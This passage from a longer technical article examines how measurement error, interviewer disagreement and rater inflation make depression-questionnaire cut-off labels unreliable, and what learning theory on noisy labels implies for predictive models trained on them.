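Gonzalez and colleagues suggest using such a curve to decide whom to retest. An assessor would set a minimum consistency and retest people in the range where the curve falls below it. As with the unreliability interval, the difficulty is that the assessor can only estimate where a person is on the curve.

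### Questions that work differently for different groups

All of this assumes that a question works the same way for everyone. A question is biased if equally depressed people from different groups tend to answer it differently. For example, if women are more willing than equally depressed men to report crying, a question about crying will add more to women's scores.

This kind of bias, like a habit of playing down symptoms, is part of the true score rather than measurement error. Two people with equally severe depression can therefore have true scores on opposite sides of the cut-off.

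To measure the effect on consistency, Gonzalez and colleagues looked for CES-D questions that worked differently for men and women and found three. They ran the calculation twice, first with the same item parameters for everyone and then with separate parameters for men and women on those three questions. The averages hardly differed, with consistency at 0.860 for men and 0.859 for women.

Average consistency was similar for men and women because men's results were more consistent below the cut-off and women's were more consistent above it, and these differences largely cancelled out. At the mean of the trait, half a standard deviation below the cut-off, consistency was 0.835 for men and 0.772 for women. These figures correspond to a false positive chance of about 9% for a man and 13% for a woman with equally severe symptoms. A model trained on such labels would learn from more false positives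 among women than among men at that level.

Gonzalez used a different detection method on a larger sample of 845 people from the same research project and found eight biased questions. Some raised men's scores and others raised women's, which helps to explain why men and women again had nearly equal average accuracy (0.894 and 0.892) and consistency (0.852 and 0.849). This is only weak confirmation because the data came from the same project, and the increase from three biased questions to eight suggests that the detection method matters.

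Consistency is also an incomplete measure of fairness. If bias raised every woman's score by ten points, many women with mild symptoms would test positive almost every time, so their results would be highly consistent even though they were wrong.

### What the fitted models leave out

Every estimate of this kind depends on the fitted model being right. Most of the models assume that a single trait explains the answers and that the answers are otherwise unrelated. A single trait fitted the CES-D answers poorly by the usual statistical measures, but Gonzalez and colleagues used it because almost everyone who uses the CES-D adds the answers into one total. They think the poor fit may have made their estimates of consistency too low. Agreement was higher than they had estimated when the students answered the same questions again in the same session, although the students may have remembered their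 answers.

A wrong model can also make a scale look better than it is. Bad sleep makes people tired whether or not they are depressed, so answers to the PHQ-9's questions about sleep and tiredness tend to rise together for a reason other than depression. If a researcher fits a model with a single trait, this extra agreement can make the questions look like more precise measures of depression than they are.

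Confidence intervals do not account for the risk that the model is wrong. For a 15-question mindfulness scale, Gonzalez estimated an average accuracy of 0.943 and, by repeatedly resampling the 522 respondents, an interval from 0.939 to 0.951. This interval reflects only the chance involved in who took part, so it would be just as narrow if the model did not fit. Emons and colleagues avoided the problem of fit by inventing their questionnaires, so their results show how well short scales can classify people when the assumptions hold exactly.

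The hypothetical repetitions are also unrealistically alike. Lee's method, for example, assumes that the item parameters and the person's trait level are the same at the second administration, as if the person answered again at the same moment and in the same mood. The estimates therefore leave out error from changing mood, as Cronbach's alpha does, and the effect of Ruth's two bad nights would count as a real difference in severity.

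Careless answers can also escape notice. A patient who ticks "several days" for every PHQ-9 question without reading them scores 9, and one who ticks "more than half the days" scores 18. Because each patient's answers are consistent, these scores can look like precise measurements of mild and moderately severe depression.

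## Evidence from repeated testing and diagnostic interviews

To find out how much a change of mood or a careless answer affects results, researchers have to repeat the questionnaire or compare it with a diagnostic interview. Repeated testing helps estimate how many people's observed scores fall on the opposite side of the cut-off from their true scores. Comparison with an interview shows how often the questionnaire and the interviewer disagree. These disagreements are more common than the misclassifications estimated from repeated testing, and random error explains only a small part of them.

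### How far scores move between occasions

The estimate of 2.06 points for the PHQ-9's standard error of measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who pooled the answers of 42,548 adults in 94 studies. The studies had recruited people outside psychiatric settings, and interviewers had diagnosed major depression in 10% of them. For each study, Wang and colleagues calculated the minimal detectable change, which is the smallest difference between two scores that measurement error alone would rarely produce:

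minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error, so their difference has twice the error variance of a single score. It uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Dividing the pooled result of 5.72 points by 1.96 × √2 gives a standard error of measurement of 2.06 points for a single score.

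A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 12 to 8 goes from positive to negative, although a change that small could be measurement error. Wang and colleagues cite two British studies that asked patients whether they felt better and put the smallest worthwhile improvement at 1.7 to 3.7 points. Patients can therefore notice improvements that are too small to confirm by comparing two PHQ-9 scores.

Results vary considerably around the pooled figure. Wang and colleagues expect a new study to find a minimal detectable change between 4.00 and 7.44 points, which corresponds to a standard error between 1.4 and 2.7. The minimal detectable change rose by 0.40 points for every additional 10% of participants who had major depression. In a clinic where half the patients have it, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, so the clinic's labels probably contain more error near the cut-off than those from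 a general survey.

Cronbach's alpha leaves out day-to-day variation, so Wang and colleagues would have preferred retest data, but few studies provide them. To justify using alpha, they cite an earlier meta-analysis that found an average alpha of 0.86 in 60 studies and an average retest reliability of 0.82 in eight. Given the spread of scores in their own data, the standard error is 2.1 points with their alpha of 0.84 and would be 2.2 with a reliability of 0.82, so on this evidence day-to-day variation adds little error.

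The retest evidence is limited, however. *Within-individual variation of measured depression symptoms* (Gough, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 studies of four depression questionnaires. Nearly all had tested people only twice, usually one or two weeks apart. The pooled retest reliability of the PHQ-9 was 0.84. It was lower in healthy people (0.79) than in people with physical illnesses (0.88), perhaps because true scores differ less among healthy people. The review found no studies of patients with depression, although a 2004 retest study that followed patients in a treatment trial for late-life depression seems to be one.

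That study, *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9*, gave some patients the questionnaire twice, exactly seven days apart. It set the smallest important change at two standard errors, or 5 points, so one standard error was 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues' minimal detectable change of 5.72 points is 2.77 standard errors, which makes their standard error about 2.1 points. By their formula, the minimal detectable change in the 2004 study would be 6.9 points. The difference need not come from day-to-day variation. Everyone in the 2004 study had enrolled in a depression trial, and Wang and colleagues' results predict a standard error close to 2.5 points for a group with so much depression.

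Scores vary much more over longer periods. *Within-individual variation of depression symptom measurement instruments in primary care* (2026) analysed the records of 195,171 British patients with at least four PHQ-9 scores. The standard deviation of a patient's scores was typically 41% of that patient's average. For someone who averages 12, that is about 4.9 points, and about three in ten scores would be below 10. But patients only needed four scores to be included, so the figure includes people who recovered or relapsed between tests. If the standard error is 2.5 points, measurement error accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in this patient's scores. This estimate is rough, because the 41% figure is lower for patients with higher average scores.

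Whether the other three-quarters matters depends on what the model is meant to predict. Real changes over the following months do not make the label wrong if the model predicts how depressed people are on the day they fill in the form. But a single form is a poor label for identifying people who are prone to depression, even if it contains no measurement error.

The earlier table of error by true score follows from these studies' estimates of the size of the error. The same estimates can be used to predict what would happen if a clinic retested its borderline patients. In the skewed population described earlier, each score is 19% less common than the one below it. Someone who scores exactly 10 has a true score of about 9.1 on average, because more of the people who score 10 have true scores below 10 than above it. With a standard error of 2.06, the chance of scoring 10 or more on an independent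 second form is about 45%, so more than half of these patients would test negative the second time even if nobody had improved.

### Moving the cut-off by one point

Two African studies that compared the PHQ-9 with a diagnostic interview show how much sensitivity and specificity change when the cut-off moves by one point. In Botswana, *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* compared the scores of 257 primary care patients with the results of a short structured interview. In South Africa, *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* used the SCID, a semi-structured interview, with 676 patients receiving long-term care for conditions such as HIV or high blood pressure.

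| Cut-off | Botswana: sensitivity | Botswana: specificity | South Africa: sensitivity | South Africa: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72.4% | 76.3% | 49.3% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 79.6% | 41.6% | 96.5% |
| 11 | 60.0% | 81.6% | 36.4% | 98.2% |

The Botswana percentages are based on 105 patients with depression and 152 without. Raising the cut-off from 10 to 11 changes the result for 12 people, 9 of whom had depression. Those 9 patients account for the fall in sensitivity of almost nine percentage points, which would have been much smaller if a few of them had answered differently.

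At the usual cut-off of 10, the questionnaire found more than two-thirds of the depressed patients in Botswana but well under half in South Africa, where patients with major depression scored only 9.4 on average. This difference is much larger than the effect of a one-point shift, so a small adjustment to the cut-off would not remove it.

### More positive scores than diagnoses

A cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-9 usually produces many more positives than a diagnostic interview does. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people were interviewed using the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). Interviewers diagnosed major depression in 1,389 people (15%), but the pooled share who scored 10 or more was 24.6%. Levis and colleagues concluded that the excess varied too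 much between studies for a statistical correction to work in any single study.

An excess of this size is expected given the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites pooled estimates of 85% for both, measured against semi-structured interviews. If 15% of people have major depression, the questionnaire correctly flags 85% of them (12.75% of the population) and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else (another 12.75%). In total it flags 25.5% of the population, and half of the positives are false. With these error rates, false positives and missed cases would be equal in number only if half the population had major depression.

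Random measurement error can't account for most of the excess over the interviews, which was more than 60%. In the earlier skewed example, random error raised the prevalence by only about a tenth, from 9.1% to 10%.

Raising a questionnaire's cut-off can correct its average estimate of prevalence but still leave large errors in individual studies. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* found that 22.2% of women scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, while 9.0% had major depression according to the SCID interview. A cut-off of 14 lowered the questionnaire's estimate to 9.0%. But across the 29 studies, the estimate at that cut-off ranged from 16.6 percentage points below the interview's to 18.3 above it.

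### Disagreement far from the cut-off

If random error caused most of the disagreement with interviews, the people affected would mostly have scores close to 10, and many do. *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version* describes a study of 1,731 pregnant women in Pakistan in which the inconsistency was largest among women who scored 10 to 14. Of the women without depression according to the SCID, 112 (8.8%) scored in that range.

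But many disagreements are too far from the cut-off for random error to explain. In the South African study, the percentages correspond to 77 patients with major depression, 45 of whom scored below 10. Only 9 of the 45 scored 8 or 9, while 15 scored 4 or less. A patient whose true score was at the cut-off would have about a 2% chance of scoring that low, even with a standard error of 2.5 points. Nearly all of the 15 must therefore have had true scores below the cut-off, so even a questionnaire without random error would have missed their depression.

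The same thing happens above the cut-off. In the original 2001 study of the PHQ-9, 67 people without major depression scored 10 or more, and 27 of them scored at least 15. Few of those 27 can have had true scores below 10.

The pooled data in Levis and colleagues' 2024 study of cut-offs allow a rough estimate of how much a perfectly precise questionnaire would help. The scores of people with major depression followed a bell curve with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 6. About 72% of such a curve is above the boundary at 9.5, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 72%. Removing random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 would reduce the standard deviation of the scores from 6 to about 5.5 and raise sensitivity to only 74%. Precision would help more with false positives, because the scores of people without major depression are skewed. If those scores are roughly exponentially distributed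 with a mean of 4, removing the error would eliminate slightly less than a fifth of the false positives.

Most of the remaining disagreement must come from differences in what the questionnaire and the interview record. An interviewer may notice that a patient habitually understates symptoms, as Ruth did. The two may also be up to two weeks apart, and a patient's condition can change in that time. Finally, a patient can score 10 on the questionnaire without having the five symptoms that define major depression.

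That last difference explains some of the excess positives but not all of the disagreement. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* applied the five-symptom rule to the questionnaire answers of 4,483 German adults and compared the results with a fully structured interview, the CIDI. With this rule, the questionnaire produced fewer cases than the interview, 2.7% against 3.9%. Only 1.5% of people were cases on both, which is just over half of the questionnaire's cases and 38% of the interview's.

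Measured sensitivity also depends on which type of interview is used as the reference. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of sleep clinics, cites pooled sensitivities for the cut-off of 10 of 88% against semi-structured interviews (slightly above the 85% already mentioned) and between 67% and 75% against fully structured ones. Specificity hardly changed. The studies may have differed in other ways, but a change in the questionnaire's random error is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

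### When two clinicians interview the same patient

A diagnosis may also change when a second clinician interviews the same patient. Before publishing DSM-5, the current major edition of its diagnostic manual, the American Psychiatric Association tested this at 11 academic centres. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports the results. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed as they usually would, then completed a computerised checklist of symptoms.

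The trials measured agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the clinicians always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For major depression, kappa was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four sites that tested the diagnosis. For post-traumatic stress disorder, it was 0.67.

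At the Houston site, for example, kappa was 0.25 for major depression, and an estimated 36% of patients had the diagnosis. These figures imply that the clinicians disagreed about roughly 35% of patients, and that when one diagnosed major depression, the other did so only 52% of the time. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same site, the clinicians disagreed about 15% of patients, and when one made the diagnosis, the other did so 82% of the time.

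The design made agreement harder than in some earlier trials. For DSM-IV, many pairs of clinicians had watched the same videotaped interview, so the patient's answers could not differ. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that scores were lower because some symptoms fluctuate over several weeks and because new diagnoses and criteria often overlapped with depression and anxiety. The Houston data fit his point about overlap. At least one clinician diagnosed major depression in 27 of the 39 patients whom the researchers had selected for mild traumatic brain injury, compared with only 28 of the 57 selected for major depression.

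In the DSM-5 field trials, clinicians agreed much better about post-traumatic stress disorder than about major depression. The trials used the same design for both, so the design cannot fully explain the lower agreement about depression. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the trials, called the questionable reliability of major depression "obviously a problem".

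The field trials, unlike the comparisons with questionnaires, provide some evidence about how often diagnoses fail to match a real condition. If two clinicians disagree about a patient who has not changed, and the patient either has major depression or does not, one of them must be wrong. Disagreement about 35% of patients would then mean that at least 17% of the individual diagnoses were wrong. The actual share could be higher, because both clinicians can make the same mistake, or lower, because some patients did change between interviews.

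The figure of 0.28 is a reason not to treat an ordinary clinical diagnosis as the correct answer. Disagreement of this size also limits the AUC that a model can achieve when researchers test it against such diagnoses. The figure does not apply directly to validation studies, which use more standardised interviews than the field trials did.

### Choosing and testing a cut-off on the same people

Many validation studies report a questionnaire's accuracy at the cut-off that performs best in their own data, which makes the mismatch with the interview look smaller than it is. Levis and colleagues measured this effect with the artificial studies mentioned earlier, treating their pooled data as the whole population. Because they combined all types of interview, the best cut-off in this population was 8, with 80.4% sensitivity and 82.0% specificity.

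| People in each artificial study | Average overestimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

Specificity was accurate to within one percentage point on average. Sensitivity was less accurate because only a tenth of the population had major depression. A study of 100 people contains about 10 cases, so a single case changes sensitivity by 10 percentage points, while one person without depression changes specificity by about one. The cut-off with the highest Youden index is often one where an unusually high share of the few depressed participants happened to score at or above it. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, sensitivity was no longer overestimated.

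Larger samples reduce this bias faster than they improve the choice of cut-off. Only 17% of the studies with 100 people, and even with 1,000 people only 33%, identified 8 as the best cut-off. Researchers often act on such results. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which 76% found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended using the new cut-off in their population.

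A developer who uses a cut-off recommended by a small validation study builds that study's sampling error into the labels. If chance differences between two validation studies lead one hospital to use a cut-off of 7 and another to use 12, a patient who scores 9 is labelled positive in the first hospital's training set and negative in the second's.

### Misread instructions

Some errors consistently push scores in one direction, as Ruth's habit of understating her symptoms did. The wording of the PHQ-9 may also cause such errors, because it asks how often each problem has "bothered" the patient. Someone who oversleeps nearly every day but doesn't mind should therefore answer "not at all".

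Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, described this situation to 503 people from the general population and to a clinical sample of 349 people with at least moderate symptoms. In the general sample, 55% gave the intended answer and 40% chose "nearly every day". In the clinical sample, the figures were 15.5% and 75%. When asked how they had filled in the questionnaire themselves, 21% of the general sample and 12% of the clinical sample said they had answered mostly by how often the problems bothered them. The rest said they had gone by how often the problems occurred, or had considered both.

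The two readings of the oversleeping question differ by three points, enough to move someone from 7 to 10. However, Panayiotou and colleagues did not find a difference in total scores on the PHQ-8, which omits the question about self-harm, between people who interpreted the question differently. Their results therefore don't show how many people cross a cut-off because of their interpretation.

In the clinical sample, people who had answered the PHQ-8 by frequency alone scored lower on a second depression questionnaire than people who had considered both frequency and bother, even though their PHQ-8 scores did not differ. This is indirect evidence that the same PHQ-8 score may correspond to somewhat milder depression in people who answer by frequency alone.

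Most people also said they would keep answering in a way the instructions did not intend, even after considering the difference. A retest study would not detect this, because a stable interpretation is part of a person's true score. It could appear as a mismatch between their answers and an interview in which the clinician asks whether the oversleeping is a problem.

### Inflated scores at the entry to drug trials

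Antidepressant trials usually require a minimum severity score, and the raters often know the threshold. A rater who wants to enrol a patient just below it has a reason to round the score up. Like misclassification from random measurement error, the resulting misclassification is concentrated near the cut-off, but it moves patients only upward.

In *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010), two people rated each patient: a rater at the trial site and a central rater who interviewed the patient by video without seeing the first rating. To enter the trial, patients needed a score above 17 from the site rater on the Hamilton scale, a depression scale that clinicians complete. Of those who met this requirement, the central rater gave 35% a score that would have excluded them.

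Deliberate or unconscious inflation is only one possible cause of the mismatch between the two interviews. Because the trial admitted patients on the basis of the site rating, it selected people whose site ratings happened to be too high. A second rating would be lower on average even if every rater were honest. But independent random errors at entry should not have affected the next ratings, and the site raters still gave higher scores than the central raters a week later. The difference had gone by the end of the trial, when patients on placebo had improved by 7.5 points according to the site raters but only 3.2 according to the central raters. Inflated entry scores may therefore also have made some patients look as if they had responded to treatment.

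In *Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies*, Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues (2026) compared 7,034 entry scores on the MADRS, another clinician-rated scale, from 20 trials. Fourteen trials used the MADRS to decide who could enter, and six used the Hamilton scale. After adjustment for how strict the entry requirement was, MADRS scores were 2.6 points higher in the trials that used the MADRS for entry. Kott and colleagues think the likely reason is that raters knew the limit. According to the abstract's disclosures, four of the six authors are employees and shareholders of Signant Health, and the other two hold shares in a second company, HMNC.

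Selection probably also explains part of this difference. A trial that admits patients by their scores on one scale, whether the MADRS or the Hamilton, selects for positive errors on that scale. Suppose that candidates' MADRS scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, the two scales correlate at 0.8, and each trial admits the more severe half. MADRS scores would then be about 1.1 points higher in the trials that used the MADRS for entry, even if raters did not inflate them.

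## What learning theory says about training on such labels

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a model can learn from data, has a large branch on wrong labels. Here a label is wrong if it puts a person on the opposite side of the cut-off from their true score. How much such errors matter depends on what the developer wants from the model, because they can distort almost every predicted probability while leaving yes-or-no predictions and the ranking of patients intact.

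### How label error flattens predicted probabilities

Suppose that a model predicts depression from a set of features *x*, such as a patient's age, sleep and medical history. Patients with the same features still differ in severity. In the simplest case, their true scores follow a normal distribution whose mean, *m*, depends on the features and whose standard deviation, τ, does not. Measurement error with a standard deviation of *s* spreads their observed scores further. The developer labels everyone who scores 10 or more as positive, so the boundary is again at 9.5. Then

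*p* = Φ((*m* − 9.5) / τ)

*q* = Φ((*m* − 9.5) / √(τ² + *s*²))

where *p* is the probability that a patient with these features has a true score above the boundary, and *q* is the probability that the patient has a positive label. The developer wants to know *p*, but a model trained on the labels learns *q*. The table shows both for a τ of 4 points and an *s* of 2.5.

| Expected true score (*m*) | True score above the boundary (*p*) | Positive label (*q*) |
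|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| 6.5 | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| 9.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 12.5 | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 15.5 | 93.3% | 89.8% |

Measurement error pulls the probabilities towards one half, which flattens the curve that links the features to the probability of a positive label. The ranking of patients stays the same because *p* and *q* both rise with *m*. Both are still one half at 9.5. In a probit model, a regression that uses Φ as its curve, the error multiplies every coefficient by τ/√(τ² + *s*²), which is 0.85 in this example.

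The flattening is stronger when the features are more informative. If τ were 2 points instead of 4, the factor would be 0.62. If the features determined the true score exactly, *p* would jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary, while *q* would still rise gradually.

Training on more patients does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of *q* more precise, and *q* is still the wrong probability.

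### When yes-or-no predictions survive

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, start from a formula that holds for any pattern of label error:

*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Among patients with a given set of features, *p* is the share who are truly positive and *q* is the share labelled positive. The error rates are *a*, the share of truly positive patients labelled negative, and *b*, the share of truly negative patients labelled positive. If *p* is 30%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, then *q* is 24% + 7%, or 31%. In this example 13% of the labels are wrong, but *q* is close to *p* because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Menon and colleagues assume that *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, so that a truly positive patient is always more likely to be labelled positive than a truly negative patient with the same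 features.

If the two flip rates are equal, with a common value *f*, the formula becomes

*q* − ½ = (1 − 2*f*)(*p* − ½)

As long as *f* is below one half, *p* and *q* are on the same side of one half, so the more likely label is also the more likely true category. This holds even if *f* varies from patient to patient. Menon and colleagues use this to prove that training on the noisy labels is consistent for plain accuracy, meaning that if a method's error rate on noisy labels approaches the lowest possible, its error rate on true labels does too.

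A model's excess error is the gap between its error rate and the lowest possible one. Its excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2*f*) times its excess error on noisy labels, where *f* here is the highest flip rate for any patient. If that rate is 40%, the multiplier is 5, so a model within one percentage point of the best on noisy labels is within five points of the best on true ones. The multiplier grows without limit as the flip rate approaches one half.

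The result also requires a sufficiently flexible model. A model that can only draw a straight boundary may have to accept errors on some patients to avoid errors on others, and label noise changes this trade-off by giving less weight to patients with high flip rates. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that some common training methods for such models can do no better than guessing, even if every label has the same chance of being wrong.

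In practice the loss of accuracy can be small. Menon and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten 6s from 7s after removing ambiguous images, so that a straight boundary separated the rest perfectly. They flipped labels more often for images closer to the boundary, then tested the models against the correct labels. Ridge regression, a standard linear method, was right 98.7% of the time with 16% of the training labels flipped, compared with 99.6% with almost none flipped. Its accuracy fell to 94.5% with 30% flipped and 82.6% with 39% flipped. The Isotron, an algorithm that also learns the shape of the probability curve, did better at the two higher noise levels (95.7% and 87.7%). However, the flip rates were equal for the two digits by design, and PHQ-9 data include ambiguous cases.

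Consistency for plain accuracy is also of little use in screening, because in a population like the earlier one of 10,000 people, a model can be highly accurate just by classifying everyone as negative. Unless the features are very informative, few patients in such a population have a *p* above one half, so a clinic that wants to find cases needs a lower threshold.

### Thresholds other than one half

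Suppose that a clinic wants to offer an interview to everyone with at least a 20% chance of being truly positive. Menon and colleagues show that, with equal flip rates, a true probability of *t* appears in the labels as

*t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*)

With a flip rate of 0.2, a true risk of 0.20 appears as 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.32. If the clinic applied its 20% threshold directly to the model's output, it would interview everyone, because even patients with no chance of being truly positive have a 20% chance of a positive label.

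Flip rates of this size are realistic when the correct label is defined by an interview diagnosis instead of a true score. Against semi-structured interviews, the PHQ-9 has a pooled sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.15. If that rate applied to every patient, a patient with a 20% chance of an interview diagnosis would have a 29% chance of a positive PHQ-9 label.

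A clinic could correct the threshold if it knew the flip rate, but if the rate varies between patients, it would need to know each patient's rate. A true risk of 0.20 appears as 0.23 for a patient with a flip rate of 0.05 and as 0.44 for one with a flip rate of 0.4, so no single threshold on the model's output identifies exactly the patients whose true risk is above 0.20.

The same shift explains why three common measures of performance have no such guarantee:

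- **Calibration.** If a model's predictions match the frequencies of noisy labels, they do not generally match the frequencies of the true categories.
- **F-score.** This measure combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. When the condition is uncommon, the threshold that maximises it is usually well below one half, so label noise moves it.
- **Balanced error.** This is the average of the error rates among true positives and true negatives, and minimising it is the same as maximising the Youden index. The best threshold equals the prevalence of the condition.

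The classifier that minimises balanced error stays the same under a simpler kind of noise, in which labels flip at one rate for all patients with the condition and at another for all patients without it. Each patient's apparent risk and the apparent prevalence then change according to the same formula, so a patient whose true risk equals the true prevalence, the threshold that minimises balanced error, still has an apparent risk equal to the apparent prevalence. With a prevalence of 10% and a flip rate of 0.2 for everyone, both become 26%. When flip rates also differ between patients within a group, the same formula no longer applies to both.

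A developer who looks only at the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, can easily miss poor calibration. The article *Calibration* cites systematic reviews showing that researchers checked calibration far less often than ranking. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of cardiovascular risk in Dutch records, found that different ways of defining the outcome and handling missing values substantially affected calibration but hardly affected ranking. The effect came from a change in the percentage of patients with a recorded event rather than from random error in a score, but label noise can also change that percentage.

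### When the ranking survives

Even if each patient's label is equally likely to flip whether it is positive or negative, ranking patients by apparent risk can put them in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues give an example in which each patient's flip rate is half the true risk. A patient with a true risk of 95% then has a flip rate of 47.5% and an apparent risk of 52%, while a patient with a true risk of 75% has an apparent risk of 56%. Both apparent risks are still above 50%, but the patient with the higher true risk now has the lower apparent risk.

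To rule this out, Menon and colleagues define boundary-consistent noise, a stricter idea than boundary noise in general. It has three conditions:

1. The flip rates depend only on a score that puts patients in the same order as their true risks.
2. Both flip rates rise or stay level until the true risk reaches one half, then fall or stay level.
3. The flip rate among true positives minus the flip rate among true negatives never increases as the score rises.

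Under these conditions, patients with a higher true risk also have a higher probability of a positive noisy label. A model trained to maximize AUC on the noisy labels therefore approaches the highest achievable AUC on the true labels as the training set grows.

Without the third condition, which is the least intuitive, the ranking can be wrong even when the first two hold. Suppose that all true positives are labelled correctly, but 40% of true negatives are labelled positive if their features give them a true risk of 50% or less. A patient with a true risk of 45% then has an apparent risk of 45% + 0.4 × 55%, or 67%. A patient with a true risk of 55% has no label error, so their apparent risk is also 55%, and they are ranked below the first patient despite their higher true risk.

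### Do cut-off labels meet these conditions?

They generally do not, even in the normal case. The next table gives the flip rates for the same patients, with τ = 4 and *s* = 2.5.

| Expected true score | Flip rate among true positives | Flip rate among true negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 28% | 6% |
| 6.5 | 23% | 11% |
| 9.5 | 18% | 18% |
| 12.5 | 11% | 23% |
| 15.5 | 6% | 28% |

The flip rates are equal only at the boundary. If a patient's features suggest mild symptoms but the true score is above 9.5, the score is usually only just above 9.5, so a small error is enough to make the label negative. The flip rate among true positives therefore falls steadily as the expected score rises, but the second condition requires it to rise or stay level up to the boundary. Wrong labels as a whole are still most common at the boundary, where they make up 18% of labels, compared with 14% at an expected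 score of 6.5 and 7% at 3.5.

Both theorems apply when the features determine the true score exactly, which few real features come close to doing. In that case, everyone with the same features is in the same true category, and the only flip rate that matters depends on the distance from the boundary.

Menon and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The normal case does not meet them, yet the direct calculation showed that the ranking and the halfway point stay the same. The two unequal flip rates offset each other at the halfway point because both the true scores and the errors are symmetrical.

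If true scores are skewed, the halfway point moves, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the true scores of patients with the same features follow an exponential distribution with a median of 9.5. Adding normal error with a standard deviation of 2.5 raises the probability of a positive label from 50% to only 50.8%.

### Groups with different amounts of error

Error that differs in size between groups is a bigger threat to the ranking. Suppose τ is still 4, but the standard error is 1.4 points in one group of patients and 2.7 in another, the ends of the range in Wang and colleagues' results.

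| | Expected true score | True risk | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient from the group with less error | 5.5 | 16% | 17% |
| Patient from the group with more error | 5.2 | 14% | 19% |

A model that can tell the groups apart would rank these two patients in the wrong order, and more training data would make this more certain. It ranks the group with more error too high relative to the other group when the true risk is below 50%, and too low when it is above 50%. For example, if two patients both have a true risk of 84%, the one in the group with more error would have an apparent risk of 80% and the other 83%.

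The model can make this mistake without an explicit group variable, using any feature that predicts the size of the error. For example, if patients who read poorly answer more erratically, a model could learn that poor reading raises the risk of depression among people with few symptoms, even if reading ability is unrelated to depression.

A reader made a similar point in a comment on Erik's *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a statistician's blog post about dichotomisation. If two groups have the same average score but standard deviations of 1 and 2, then 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below a cut-off half a point under the average. Erik replied that whether to call such a difference spurious is partly a matter of opinion. For cut-off labels, the difference is real if true scores vary more in one group, because more of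 its members are then beyond the cut-off, but it is false if only the errors are larger.

### A floor that more data cannot lower

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a result that seems to contradict Menon and colleagues. They allow the flip rates to depend on both the features and the true category, and assume only that the two rates never add up to more than some number ρ below 1. For any training method and any number of patients, the expected excess error is then at least ρ/16 in some situation.

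Their proof uses three types of patient. One type is always truly positive and another always truly negative, so only the third is uncertain. With a ρ of 0.4, Im and Grigas construct two possible populations:

- In one, 62.5% of the uncertain patients are truly positive, and 20% of these true positives have negative labels.
- In the other, 37.5% of the uncertain patients are truly positive, and 20% of the true negatives have positive labels.

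Half of the uncertain patients have positive labels in both populations, so the training data look the same. Yet the best prediction for these patients is positive in one population and negative in the other. Any method therefore has to guess which prediction is better, and by the theorem the loss of accuracy is at least 0.4/16, or 2.5 percentage points.

The two papers are compatible because this construction flips labels in only one direction for the uncertain patients. With equal flip rates below one half, a true risk of 62.5% could never appear as 50%. Im and Grigas note that learning is possible when the flip rates are equal. Their theorem concerns the worst case among all permitted patterns of error, so a particular set of labels may not have such a floor.

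Im and Grigas's upper limit also gives little indication of how bad noisy labels usually are. For plain accuracy with unlimited data, they show that training on noisy labels adds at most 3ρ to the error rate. When ρ is 0.4, that limit is 120 percentage points, which is more than an error rate can rise.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a more useful way to tell whether noise merely slows learning or sets a floor. For two categories, they define the relative signal strength as

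(*q* − ½) / (*p* − ½)

or zero if this is negative. It compares how clearly the noisy labels and the true categories point to an answer. It is zero where the most likely label differs from the most likely true category, and patients in that region are the source of the floor. Elsewhere, a low value means that the developer needs more data.

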